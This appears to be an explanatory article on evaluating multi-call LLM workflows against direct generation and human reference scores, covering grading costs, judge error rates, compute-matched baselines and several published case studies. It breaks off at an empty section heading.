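# Evaluating LLM agent workflows when gold labels are costly: human scores and direct generation as a dual baseline

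## The evaluation problem and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that receives text and returns text, and one such exchange is a call. A workflow is a system that produces one output through several calls, possibly with tools, assigned roles, critique or revision. Developers build workflows to summarise medical records, review contracts, write code and work through diagnostic cases, usually because they hope several calls will produce better work than one. Testing this requires comparing the outputs, which is slow and expensive for long written work because a qualified person has to read and judge each text.

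In one common design, separate LLM calls draft, critique and revise an output. To summarise a forty-page report, for example, the first call receives the report and returns a draft summary. The second receives the report and the draft and returns a list of faults, such as an omitted finding, a miscopied figure or a claim stronger than the report supports. The third receives the report, the draft and the list, and returns a revised summary. The program may repeat the critique and revision until the list comes back empty or it reaches a limit on rounds. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls this loop "evaluator-optimizer". It uses "workflow" only for systems whose steps a programmer has fixed in advance, and "agent" for systems in which the model chooses its own next step. The distinction matters little for judging the final output, so "workflow" can cover both.

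Even a single round of this sends the forty pages through the model three times instead of once, makes the user wait for three answers in succession, and adds code to maintain. The natural alternative is direct generation, which is the output of the same model on the same input without the workflow, in the simplest case from a single call. The quantity of interest is the lift, which is the workflow's score minus the direct-generation score on the same items. Anthropic advises developers to add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes", and says that for many applications a well-prepared single call is usually enough.

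Reviewing an answer can make it worse. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined one run of ChatEval, a workflow in which several model roles discuss an answer, on school-level arithmetic problems. Among the 371 problems where they could identify the first answer, the discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. They also compared ChatEval and five other published designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same model throughout. On the pooled 3,302 tasks, five of the six designs scored below the single agent, by 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points. ChatEval was among the five, although it used 4.34 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) as the single agent. The sixth design, EvoAgent, scored about three points higher than the single agent in each of three runs.

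Those pooled figures hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval beat the single agent by 22 points on a test of following explicit instructions, but scored 4% against the agent's 49% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A builder therefore has to measure the gain on the task at hand rather than rely on a gain reported for another. These figures also don't measure the gain over one call, since the single agent could take up to fifteen steps and run code. Such an agent is still a reasonable comparison, because *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent, in one continuing conversation, could match workflows assembled from several copies of the same model at lower cost.

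### Why gold labels are costly

A gold label is a judgment of correctness or quality that an evaluation treats as true, usually because qualified people made it. Labeling an answer to an arithmetic problem takes almost no work, since a script can compare the answer with the key. A summary has no such key, so the grader must know what the source contains before deciding what the summary got wrong or left out. Omissions are harder to catch than errors because the summary contains no sign of them.

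Published timings show how long expert grading takes. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), clinicians graded model-written summaries of patient records on a nine-part questionnaire and averaged ten minutes per evaluation. Larger pieces of work take longer. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The design called for nine comparisons per task for each model, across 220 tasks. If graders had made those comparisons one at a time, evaluating a single model would have taken about 2,000 hours of professional time.

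Few people can do this grading, and they have other work. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on choosing which items to send to human graders, cites a price of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists.

Evaluation is also difficult because a good summary can take many forms. Two competent writers will choose different words, a different order and, within limits, different facts. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE score a text by the words it shares with a reference text, so they penalise a sound summary for using other words and can reward a false one that matches the reference's wording. Croxford and colleagues report that such metrics correlate poorly with human evaluation in medicine. Human graders disagree too, and not only through carelessness. Those in *GDPval* also weighed structure, style and relevance, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time. A stable label may therefore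 require several graders for each item, which multiplies the cost.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) shows the effect of this pressure on a project that needed quality scores for 54 directories of computer code. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then tuned a model until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a five-point scale, and had it score the other 39. Wahi argues against giving a model's verdict this much authority, but writes that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

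### Judges and their errors

A judge is a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. The best judge that Croxford and colleagues tested took 22 seconds and about five cents to do an evaluation that took a clinician ten minutes. But judges make two kinds of mistakes, and a single overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of truly unacceptable outputs that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Such a judge rejects 10% of acceptable outputs and accepts 30% of unacceptable ones. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and it scores every system at 100% regardless of quality.

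To estimate these two rates, an evaluator needs a calibration set of items graded by both people and the judge. The human grades show which outputs were acceptable, and comparing the judge's grades with them shows how often the judge errs in each direction. The practitioners' guide *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends treating a workflow as a black box, setting a precise success rule for each task, and checking the result with human review or a validated judge. Its advice on using a validated judge presupposes this calibration step. The rates can differ between systems, since a judge may, for instance, favour text from its own model family.

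The meaning of "true" here depends on a convention. Lee and colleagues assume either that people do not disagree or that a rule fixed beforehand settles their disagreements. When graders agree on seven items in ten, that rule decides the other three, so an evaluator should state it.

### Two questions, two baselines

If a builder reports that a workflow produces acceptable summaries two times in three, the figure is not useful without something to compare it with. Comparing it with direct generation, in which the model does the task without the workflow, shows whether the workflow adds anything. Comparing it with people's own work on the same task shows how far the result is from competent human work. "Dual baseline" is a convenient label for using both comparisons, not a named standard. It combines two old practices, removing a component to see what it contributed and scoring people on the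 test that machines take.

"Human score" can mean different things. A human rating is the score a person gives to an output, whether a person or a system produced it. A human reference score is the score that people's work receives under the same grading as the systems. Human agreement is how closely independent people agree when they grade or label the same items. *GDPval* contains all three. The graders' rankings are human ratings, the professional's own deliverable, which the models had to match, provides the human reference, and the 71% is agreement between graders. Only the human reference score belongs beside a workflow's score as a baseline, so the 71% is not a target for a workflow's score.

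Each baseline misleads when used alone. One example is a study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026. Their workflow, MAI-DxO, assigns one model several roles, some for proposing diagnoses and others for looking for weaknesses in them or choosing the next test. In the task, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system starts from a short case summary and orders tests or asks questions, turn by turn, before it commits to a diagnosis. A judge then scores the diagnosis against the known answer. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) opens with the comparison most readers will remember, that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

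GPT-5 outperformed physicians both with and without the workflow. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian news report on the study, gives the scores for the 304 hard cases. Physicians with reference works and internet access diagnosed 36.1% correctly, GPT-5 with no workflow 78.9%, and the MAI-DxO workflow running on GPT-5 83.2%. The model alone accounts for about 43 of the 47 points between the workflow and the physicians, and the workflow adds 4.3. Direct generation still takes many calls here because the task unfolds in turns, but it doesn't divide the work into roles. The physicians were generalists working alone, and specialists or a team might have scored higher.

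A workflow can be worth having even if its lift is small. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 preprint of the same project, OpenAI's o3 model alone reached 78.6% while ordering tests worth $7,850 per case. One configuration of the workflow reached 79.9% with tests worth $2,397. A lift of 1.3 points would hardly persuade anyone to use the workflow, but a saving of more than two thirds on tests might. A builder who expects the workflow to save money therefore has to measure cost as well.

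The opposite mistake is to compare a workflow only with direct generation, or a similar machine baseline, and report only the gain. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that call for web research, file inspection and tool use, Fu and colleagues found that the workflow Jarvis solved 77 tasks in a single run, against 62 for their single agent. That is a respectable gain of nine percentage points, but Jarvis still failed 88 tasks, and a prospective user could not learn that from the gain alone.

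### A worked example

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A company wants summaries of 100 documents and obtains three for each: one by direct generation, one from a draft, critique and revise workflow built on the same model, and one from an expert who does this work for a living. Graders who don't know where each summary came from read it beside its source document and mark it acceptable or unacceptable. Their verdicts serve as the gold labels.

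| Source of the summaries | Acceptable, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Direct generation | 58 |
| Workflow | 66 |
| Expert | 78 |

The lift is 66 minus 58, or 8 percentage points, and the workflow scores 12 points below the expert. One can also express the lift as a share of the distance from direct generation to the expert, called the gap closed. The workflow improves on a single call to the model, but the lift could shrink in a compute-matched comparison, where direct generation may use as much compute as the workflow. Graders rejected 34 of the workflow's 100 summaries, but they also rejected 22 of the expert's, so a company that demanded perfection from the workflow would be asking for more than it gets from the person it pays now.

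A change in either baseline score could change the verdict on the workflow. If direct generation had produced 65 acceptable summaries, the workflow's gap to the expert would be the same, but its extra calls would have produced only one more acceptable summary in a hundred. If the expert had managed only 66, the company could say that its workflow matched professional work, though the lift would still be 8.

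Grading is the expensive part. At the ten minutes apiece that the clinicians needed for theirs, one grader would spend 50 hours on the 300 summaries, and a second opinion would add to that. An LLM judge that takes 22 seconds and costs five cents per summary would finish in under two hours for about $15. But the company wouldn't know how reliable its verdicts were, and would still need people to grade some of the summaries to find out.

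## Choosing the direct-generation baseline

In the worked example, one plain call per document produced 58 acceptable summaries. With a better prompt, or with three attempts and a way to choose among them, the same model might have reached 62 or 65. The 8-point lift would then have shrunk with no change to the workflow. Lift is the workflow's score minus the baseline's, so a careless baseline can raise it as easily as a good workflow can.

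### A ladder of baselines

Builders can choose from at least five baselines, which range roughly from weak to strong. Each rules out a different explanation for a workflow's lead.

| Baseline | What the model gets | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One plain call | The task and the input | The whole package of prompts, tools, extra calls and structure beats a first attempt |
| One tuned call | A prompt that someone has worked on as hard as on the workflow's prompts | Better instructions alone don't explain the gain |
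| Several samples, with a vote or a selector | As many attempts as the workflow makes calls | Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain |
| One agent with the same tools | The workflow's tools and many steps, under one controller | Tool access and the chance to keep working don't explain the gain |
| One conversation that runs the workflow's own steps | The same role prompts in the same order, in one history | Keeping the steps in separate calls helped |

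It is easy to read too much into a comparison with one plain call, though the comparison itself is simple to run. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a workflow that turns an idea summary and a log of experiments into a complete research paper, with separate roles for the outline, figures, literature review, writing and revision. Its baseline, called "Single Agent", drafts the whole paper in one call. On materials drawn from 100 papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an automated reviewer accepted 22% of the workflow's papers, 4% of the single call's and 63% of the human originals. A second automated reviewer accepted 81%, 72% and 94%. The paper presents the single call as a test of whether the task needs several agents, but the comparison can't settle that because the workflow also searched the literature and revised its drafts against simulated reviews. One agent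 with the same opportunities might have done as well.

Prompts alone can make a large difference to scores, so comparing a carefully written workflow with a one-line request is partly a comparison of prompts. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 28,568 small workflows for logic puzzles, all running on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and looked for features that went with high scores. On searches held back for testing, workflows with longer prompts than the median scored about 12 points higher on the typical puzzle. The best communication pattern, a shared document that the roles add to in turn, was associated with a gain of about 13 points. They don't claim that prompt length itself causes the gain.

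Sampling the model several times tests whether a workflow's extra calls help only because they give the model more attempts. For short answers, the baseline uses the most frequent answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A vote of three is right when at least two attempts are, so its probability of being right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. For a vote of five, it is 0.683. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three lowers the probability to 0.352. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong, so more samples don't always make a stronger baseline. Summaries have no most frequent answer, so a builder needs another way to choose among them, usually a judge, and that judge should not also grade the result.

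A workflow that uses tools needs a baseline that can use them too. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRAID, a benchmark made of bundles of three or five questions on documents, charts, mathematics and other subjects. The inputs were supplied as files, which a call without tools could not open. With GPT-5.6-luna, a single call scored 28.25%, one agent with the full set of tools scored 41.99%, and the paper's workflow, InFlowOP, scored 49.37%. The workflow scored 21 points higher than the single call, but the agent had already gained 14 of those points without the workflow.

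An agent with tools can also score lower than a single call. On BRAID's physics questions, GPT-5.6-luna scored 18.84% in a single call, 14.94% as an agent with tools, and 17.34% inside the workflow. A builder who had run only the agent baseline would have reported a 2.4-point gain, even though the workflow scored 1.5 points below the single call.

### What to hold fixed

Comparing a workflow with direct generation isolates the workflow's effect only if everything else stays the same: the model and its version, the inputs, the tools, the required answer format and the grader. Fu and colleagues include such conditions in their definition of workflow lift, which is the change in accuracy and cost when a multi-agent workflow replaces a reference single agent. They hold constant the base model, task loader, step limits, tool interface, answer format, evaluator and token accounting.

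The setup around a model can make a large difference to its score. In Fu and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 solved 62 of 165 GAIA tasks as a single agent and 110 in a team of agents running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model and tasks were the same, but the surrounding software, task batching and execution limits differed. The researchers therefore treat the second figure as a separate case study and don't credit the 48 extra tasks to teamwork.

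Small mistakes can also decide a comparison. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) compared ways of dividing a tax decision among agents and discovered partway through that one worker lacked the invoice lines it needed to compute an amount. One configuration had been failing such cases for that reason alone. The baseline meant to receive extra prompt tuning had also run with its old prompt, because someone had skipped the tuning step and the program fell back without warning. Santos fixed both faults and repeated the runs. The second fault is more worrying for other builders because it produces a plausible number that favours the workflow.

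The comparison also needs a rule for retries, because a workflow can often repeat one failed step, while a single agent has to redo its whole answer. Santos let each system retry at its natural unit and counted the retries as part of its cost, which seems fairer than requiring both to make the same number of calls.

### Units for matching compute

Evaluators have matched compute, or could match it, on at least four quantities, and all of them leak.

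Thinking tokens are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give single-agent and multi-agent systems the same thinking-token budget. This measure excludes the text a model reads, so if a workflow sends a forty-page report through the model three times, the second and third readings add nothing to the count. The budget is also a ceiling that a system need not reach. With a ceiling of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 thinking tokens on average as a single agent and around 500 in a workflow of successive steps.

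A total-token budget includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. But it weights both equally, although they usually have different prices, and the baseline may have no good use for the extra tokens. Santos used them for a longer role description, worked examples and room for notes, and accuracy rose by one point.

Turns, or steps, are easy to count and limit, but a turn can hold ten tokens or ten thousand, and a cap on each agent doesn't cap the workflow's total. Fu and colleagues applied the same step limits to every agent run but let each workflow start as many runs as its design required. One workflow used a third as many tokens as the single agent, and another used more than four times as many.

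Cost in dollars is the closest measure to what a buyer cares about, and it allows comparisons between a large model used once and a small one used many times. But it depends on one provider's prices on one date. It also leaves out waiting time, which in the tax study rose from a median of 11.8 seconds for the single agent to 15.8 seconds for a two-worker arrangement. It is sensible to match systems on the unit that limits the user and report the observed figures for the others.

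### Six designs against one agent

In the broadest of these comparisons, Fu and colleagues tested six multi-agent designs against a single agent in a framework they call BenchAgent. All the systems used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The table shows each system's average accuracy on the 3,302 pooled tasks and its token use.

| System | Pooled accuracy | Tokens per task, relative to the single agent |
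|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 0.49 |

ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and still scored lower, so more compute probably wouldn't help them. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen also scored lower, but they used less than half as many tokens as the single agent. Some of their deficit may come from stopping early, and this comparison can't separate that from the effect of coordination.

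The steady lead of EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, provides limited reassurance because all three runs used the same tasks. They therefore show how much results vary with the model's randomness, but not with the choice of tasks. Most of the lead also comes from one benchmark. On average, EvoAgent answered about 101 more tasks correctly than the single agent, and 65 of those were in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. On the other nine benchmarks, it led by about 1.2 points. In a single run on GAIA, EvoAgent solved 60 tasks and the single agent solved 62.

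Changing the model can reverse a result. On GAIA, Jarvis outscored the single agent with GPT-4.1 but scored lower with Qwen3-32B, 26.06% to 30.91%. The other five designs also scored below the single agent with Qwen3-32B.

In the ChatEval run that lost more right answers than it gained, Fu and colleagues traced one case where the correct answer was present in the roles' messages but missing from the final output, though they don't claim that the discussion caused the reversals in general. Builders can check for this in their own systems by saving the first draft and grading it alongside the final version. In a draft, critique and revise workflow, the first draft is a direct-generation output made with the workflow's own drafting prompt, so it can also serve as a tuned-call baseline without any extra generation.

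### One model playing every role

For workflows built on a single model, the most demanding baseline is the same workflow run in one conversation. In the procedure from *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a program keeps one chat history. When the workflow would hand over to the next role, the program appends that role's instructions and asks the same model to continue. If the role calls a tool, the program runs the tool and appends the result. The order of the roles and the branching rules do not change.

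The paper proves that this yields the same distribution of transcripts as separate copies of the model, under three conditions. The tools must act predictably on a given input, the choice of the next step must depend only on the visible history and tool outputs, and the model must generate text deterministically or with shared randomness. Both versions then give the same model the same instructions and history at each step, so the distribution of outputs matches at every step and therefore over the whole transcript.

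The proof assumes that every role in the workflow sees the full history, but many workflows hide part of it on purpose. A critic may see the draft but not the drafter's reasoning, and debaters may answer before reading one another's answers. Running these roles in a single conversation removes their independence, and any resulting drop in score measures how much the separation helped.

The saving comes from processing fewer tokens. Suppose a report is 20,000 tokens long, a draft 1,000 and a list of faults 500. Three separate calls process 20,000, then 21,000, then 21,500 tokens, or 62,500 in total. A single conversation can reuse the KV cache, the model's internal record of text it has already processed, so only the new tokens are processed at each step, 21,500 in total.

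The evidence that one conversation can match separate agents comes from seven benchmarks, run mainly on GPT-4o-mini, with checks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 8B. In a pilot, the single conversation also matched one automatically designed workflow that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper also introduces OneFlow, an algorithm that searches for workflows suited to running as a single conversation, with fewer roles and longer prompts. The proof doesn't cover workflows that combine different models, since one model can't reproduce another's answers or reuse its cache. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so a builder should repeat the test on the model they intend to use.

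### The argument from information theory

Tran and Kiela offer a reason to expect a single agent to hold its own. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that no processing of a signal can add information about its source. The steps are these:

1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass to one another.
2. The agents write M from C alone, perhaps with some randomness. Someone who has C therefore learns nothing further about Y from M.
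3. By the inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
4. Anyone who holds C can imitate any method of answering from M, by first generating M as the workflow would and then applying the method. The lowest achievable error from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable error from M.
5. If the single agent makes full use of C, it does at least as well as the workflow.

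Step 2 fails when an agent brings in new information, for example by searching the web halfway through and passing on facts that C never contained. Tran and Kiela tested text-only questions and leave tools out of scope. A single agent with the same search tool could find the same facts, so this exception is a reason to give the baseline the tool rather than to favour multiple agents.

Many workflows also pass on more than M. In the draft, critique and revise loop, the last call receives the source again along with the draft and the list of faults. C and M together carry exactly as much information about the answer as C alone, so the inequality predicts no loss. It is an argument against designs that give the next agent a summary without the source.

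Step 5 relies on the strongest assumption. The "lowest achievable error" is the error of an ideal predictor that can work out everything its context implies. Real models can't always do this. They get arithmetic problems wrong even though C already contains all the information needed to determine the answer. A correct intermediate result adds no information in the technical sense, but it saves a real model a great deal of work. The theorem therefore doesn't settle which design will do better on tasks that are difficult because the answer is hard to work out, rather than because facts are missing.

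Tran and Kiela concede part of this. If a model uses its context badly, it answers from a damaged version of C, which is not guaranteed to beat M. They tested this by deliberately damaging the input to Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent led when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but a sequential workflow was clearly better at 70%. Blanking out tokens gave a similar crossover, but deleting them did not. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. That last test looks most like a long, cluttered report, so the exception may be narrower in practice than in theory.

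### Results at equal thinking budgets

The main experiment used FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, both of which require chaining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tran and Kiela ran five multi-agent designs at six budgets. The table gives accuracy for three of those designs, averaged over all models and both question sets. "Sequential" splits a question into steps, and "ensemble" has a judge pick among independent answers.

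| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

An evaluator who tested only at 100 tokens would have found debate eight points ahead of the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount that budget because it leaves no room for useful reasoning, and report that at every larger one the single agent was either best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. By 10,000 tokens, its lead over debate and the ensemble is under a point. For those two designs at generous budgets, a tie is a fairer description than the title's claim that single agents outperform, though a tie still favors the single agent because it is simpler.

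Prompt wording also affected the results. On MuSiQue at the largest budget, an instruction to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering raised the single agent's score on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 33.8% to 36.9%, but it did not help the two open models in the same way.

On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the sequential workflow correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent missed, but missed 124 that the single agent got right. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the workflow's reasoning but not in its final output. The same happened to the single agent on 9 of those 72 questions.

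### The VAT pilot

Santos is an example of an honest near miss. The task is to decide how value-added tax applies to a cross-border sale: the type of goods or services sold, which country's rules govern the sale, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer or the seller accounts for the tax. A deterministic rule engine supplied the correct answers for 40 synthetic cases, so the gold labels cost nothing. Every system used the same lower-cost model and attempted each case five times.

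The baseline was a single tool-using agent with a prompt tuned on eight separate cases and up to three repair attempts. It scored 75.5%. A two-worker workflow, in which one worker classified the sale and found the jurisdiction and the other settled the rest, scored 83.0% but used about 23% more tokens. Santos had named this workflow as the test case before seeing any results. With a larger prompt, tuned to bring its token use within 10% of the workers', the single agent scored 76.5%. The workers still led by 6.5 points (95% interval −2.5 to 16.5).

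The rule for interpreting this result was fixed in advance. If the difference was not statistically significant and its interval included zero, the paper would describe any advantage as consistent with a prompt-budget explanation. Both conditions held, and the paper describes the result that way. Without the rule, a writer could have interpreted the same numbers differently, because the estimate favours the two workers and the extra tokens gained the single agent only one point. Santos acknowledges this and calls the finding inconclusive rather than null.

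The pilot was small. Santos estimates that about 90 cases would be enough to detect effects of around 0.3 standard deviations of the case-by-case differences. The token-matched difference is smaller, at 0.2, and by the same arithmetic would need nearly 200 cases. Grading that many is cheap with a rule engine but not with clinicians or lawyers, and many workflow evaluations will use far fewer.

### Where workflows have won

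The evidence for workflows is strongest on tasks that divide naturally. Guo and colleagues' system, InFlowOP, breaks a task into its smallest parts, merges parts where that lowers an estimated cost, and assigns each to a specialist agent. As it runs, it checks each result against that step's conditions and repairs only the step that failed. Guo and colleagues gave the single agent the same number of turns on every task, and InFlowOP still scored higher by 10.68 points on GPT-5-mini, 11.97 on GPT-5.4-mini and 7.38 on GPT-5.6-luna. Building and running a workflow four times and keeping the best outcome reached 43.82% on GPT-5.6-luna, compared with InFlowOP's 49.37%, so repeated attempts don't explain the result either.

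Dividing the work wasn't enough to produce those gains. With Qwen3.5-9B, a workflow assembled by a simple greedy method scored 15.49%, below the single agent's 17.38%, while the full system reached 25.13%. However, equal turns don't guarantee equal token use, and Guo and colleagues bundled separate questions together in BRAID to create tasks that a single agent couldn't handle. Their results are good evidence that a workflow can beat a strong baseline on such tasks, but they don't show how often ordinary work resembles those tasks.

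The puzzle results of Cadet and colleagues are more dramatic and harder to interpret. On a navigation puzzle, one call to GPT-5.4 solved 10% of the instances, while workflows made only of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 89.1%. On magic squares, the figures were 3.3% and 35.9%. Programs checked every answer, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. But each workflow could make up to 20 calls against the baseline's one, and the search that designed the workflows scored them on the same 20 instances per puzzle used for these results. Selection probably doesn't explain the 79-point gain on the navigation puzzle, but extra attempts might explain a good part of it. A baseline that sampled GPT-5.4 up to the same cost would have helped show how much.

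Anthropic's research system is the best-known case from industry. According to Santos, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research benchmark, at roughly 15 times the token cost. Such a multiple needs a stated baseline, because 15 times the cost of an ordinary chat is very different from 15 times the cost of a single agent's run. Tran and Kiela cite the same report for the view that much of the advantage comes from the additional compute. The extra compute doesn't invalidate the gain. Research agents bring in new information as they work, so the argument from the data processing inequality doesn't apply to them, and a user who values the answer enough may gladly pay for the tokens. Such a comparison supports the claim that the system improves quality by using more compute. Testing whether its structure also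 helps requires a comparison with a single agent given the same budget.

### Choosing when labels are scarce

Running all five baselines uses few tokens but takes a lot of grading time. For the company with 100 documents, each additional baseline means 100 more summaries to read, which would take one grader nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. The company has time for perhaps two baselines.

One baseline should be the plain call, since that is what a user would do without the workflow, and since it can outperform more elaborate systems, as it did on the physics questions in BRAID. The other should be the strongest alternative the company would seriously consider deploying. Its workflow has three steps, no tools and one underlying model, so the natural candidate is the same three prompts in a single conversation. Using an agent with a web browser would also measure the effect of web access,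 which the company isn't trying to test. If the workflow did search for outside sources, the second baseline should be a single agent with the same search tool and a comparable budget. Before anyone grades a summary, the company should write down the baselines, the unit of compute and the margin that would count as a win.

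## Deciding what counts as a better output

The measured gain from using an agent also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, scored the same outputs in several ways, and the gain ranged from half a percentage point to more than seven points.

The task was to match classical texts with their English translations. Human editors had divided 452 texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan into short segments and paired each segment with its English. Metzger kept the original-language segments but joined the English into one continuous string. For each segment, a system had to copy out the English that translates it. The editors' pairings served as the answer key for 9,833 segments.

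Three systems used the same model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Direct generation was a single call without tools. The agent could write code, search the web and run a validator, a script that checks an answer's structure without access to the answer key. The agent made a median of nine calls per text. The third system passed the agent's saved answer to an auditor, a different model that could return it for up to four revisions.

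| Outcome | Direct generation | Agent | Agent's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments recovered, main score | 93.4% | 93.9% | 0.54 points (−0.02 to 1.17) |
| Segments recovered, strict matching | 91.5% | 92.7% | 1.19 points (0.25 to 2.39) |
| Segments recovered, invalid outputs score zero | 86.6% | 93.9% | 7.28 points (3.90 to 11.10) |
| Segments with a judged defect | 1.44% | 0.70% | 0.75 points fewer (0.17 to 1.42) |

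Each figure is an average over the four languages. The auditor made almost no difference on these texts, changing the three recovery scores by at most 0.03 points. But someone writing about the agent could cite a correct number to support saying either that it had no clear advantage or that it led by seven points.

### Strict and lenient matching

The main score counts a segment as recovered if its English matches the editors' exactly, except that a punctuation mark may fall on the other side of a segment boundary. Suppose the editors end one segment after "He said," and start the next with an opening quotation mark. A system that puts the quotation mark at the end of the first segment still gets credit for both. Added, deleted or altered marks still count as errors. Metzger did not extend this tolerance to words, since a rule that allowed one extra word would also allow an inserted "not".

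Strict matching removes the allowance, which hurts direct generation more than the agent. The allowance alone had made 184 segments match for direct generation and 120 for the agent, and two Tibetan texts account for 58 of the 64-segment difference. In those texts, the editors attached each opening quotation mark to the end of the preceding segment, while direct generation put it at the start of the speech. This mismatch explains almost all of the increase in the agent's advantage from 0.54 to 1.19 points. The interval under strict matching excludes zero, but few readers of the aligned texts would care about most of the increase.

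### Outputs that fail

Fifteen of the 452 direct outputs failed the validator, and none of the agent's did. The task required the English to be reproduced exactly, but the direct call made small changes. It added quotation marks, altered letters in Sanskrit names that already contained scanning errors, and in the worst case skipped a 12-word phrase.

The main score still gives credit for correct segments in a faulty file, and 664 of the 746 segments in the 15 faulty files were correct. Scoring those files as zero accounts for nearly all of the jump to 7.28 points. In two of them, every segment was correct and the only fault was curly quotation marks instead of straight ones.

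A score of zero is fair if the next program rejects the whole file, but harsh if an editor can fix it in a minute. The result also depends on the rule that the direct call's first complete answer was final. Five of the failures were among 40 texts that Metzger had set aside for repeat runs. All 40 outputs were valid on the first repeat, and 37 were valid on the second. A direct call with the same validator and permission to retry would probably have removed much of the agent's seven-point lead, and it belongs among the baselines.

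The agent didn't need the validator's corrections either. In 445 of 452 sessions, it used code to extract the English from the supplied text, and the validator never reported an error. A builder could give direct generation a similar advantage by asking the model for the boundary positions and having an ordinary program copy the text.

Failed outputs have to stay in the count, whatever the penalty. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed language for describing benchmarks, records invalid outputs and failed runs separately from valid answers that scored zero, but still counts them as zeros in the average. Dropping them can change a result considerably. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models assess their own limits, one type of failure fell by 72.9% between two conditions when the analysis left out missing outputs, and by 55.5% when it counted them as incorrect.

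Some failures come from the test setup, however. *AOS-Bench* (2026) describes a task graded by a model that needed an access key, which the test environment didn't supply. The grader never ran, so all 189 recorded attempts scored zero, including some that had produced the requested work. Excluding this and similar tasks moved the model Kimi-K3 from second place to fourth on the benchmark's heavy workloads.

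*MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain run by models, recorded each failed call as an order of zero and a broken rule, as if the model had chosen to order nothing. One model's calls failed because the account exceeded its request limit, and the failures stopped once the software stayed within the limit. Another model used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. It seems right to rerun failures like the first, count those like the second against the system, and report the number of each. Metzger followed much the same policy, resending identical requests after lost connections and provider errors but never regenerating a completed answer.

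### Evidence that needs no labels

The validator checks that the answer follows the required format, that the English fragments reproduce the supplied text in order, and that every segment has an entry. None of this requires the answer key, so a builder can run a check like this on every output at almost no cost. For summaries, a script could check that the text is complete and within its length limit, that quotations match the source word for word, and that every figure appears in the report.

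These checks can show that an output is bad, but not that it is good. Metzger also tested four pipelines that split the English into sentences and match them to segments by numerical similarity. All four produced valid output for every text, yet recovered only 58% to 77% of the segments. A ranking by validity alone would have placed them above the direct call, which recovered 93%.

### Errors and defensible departures

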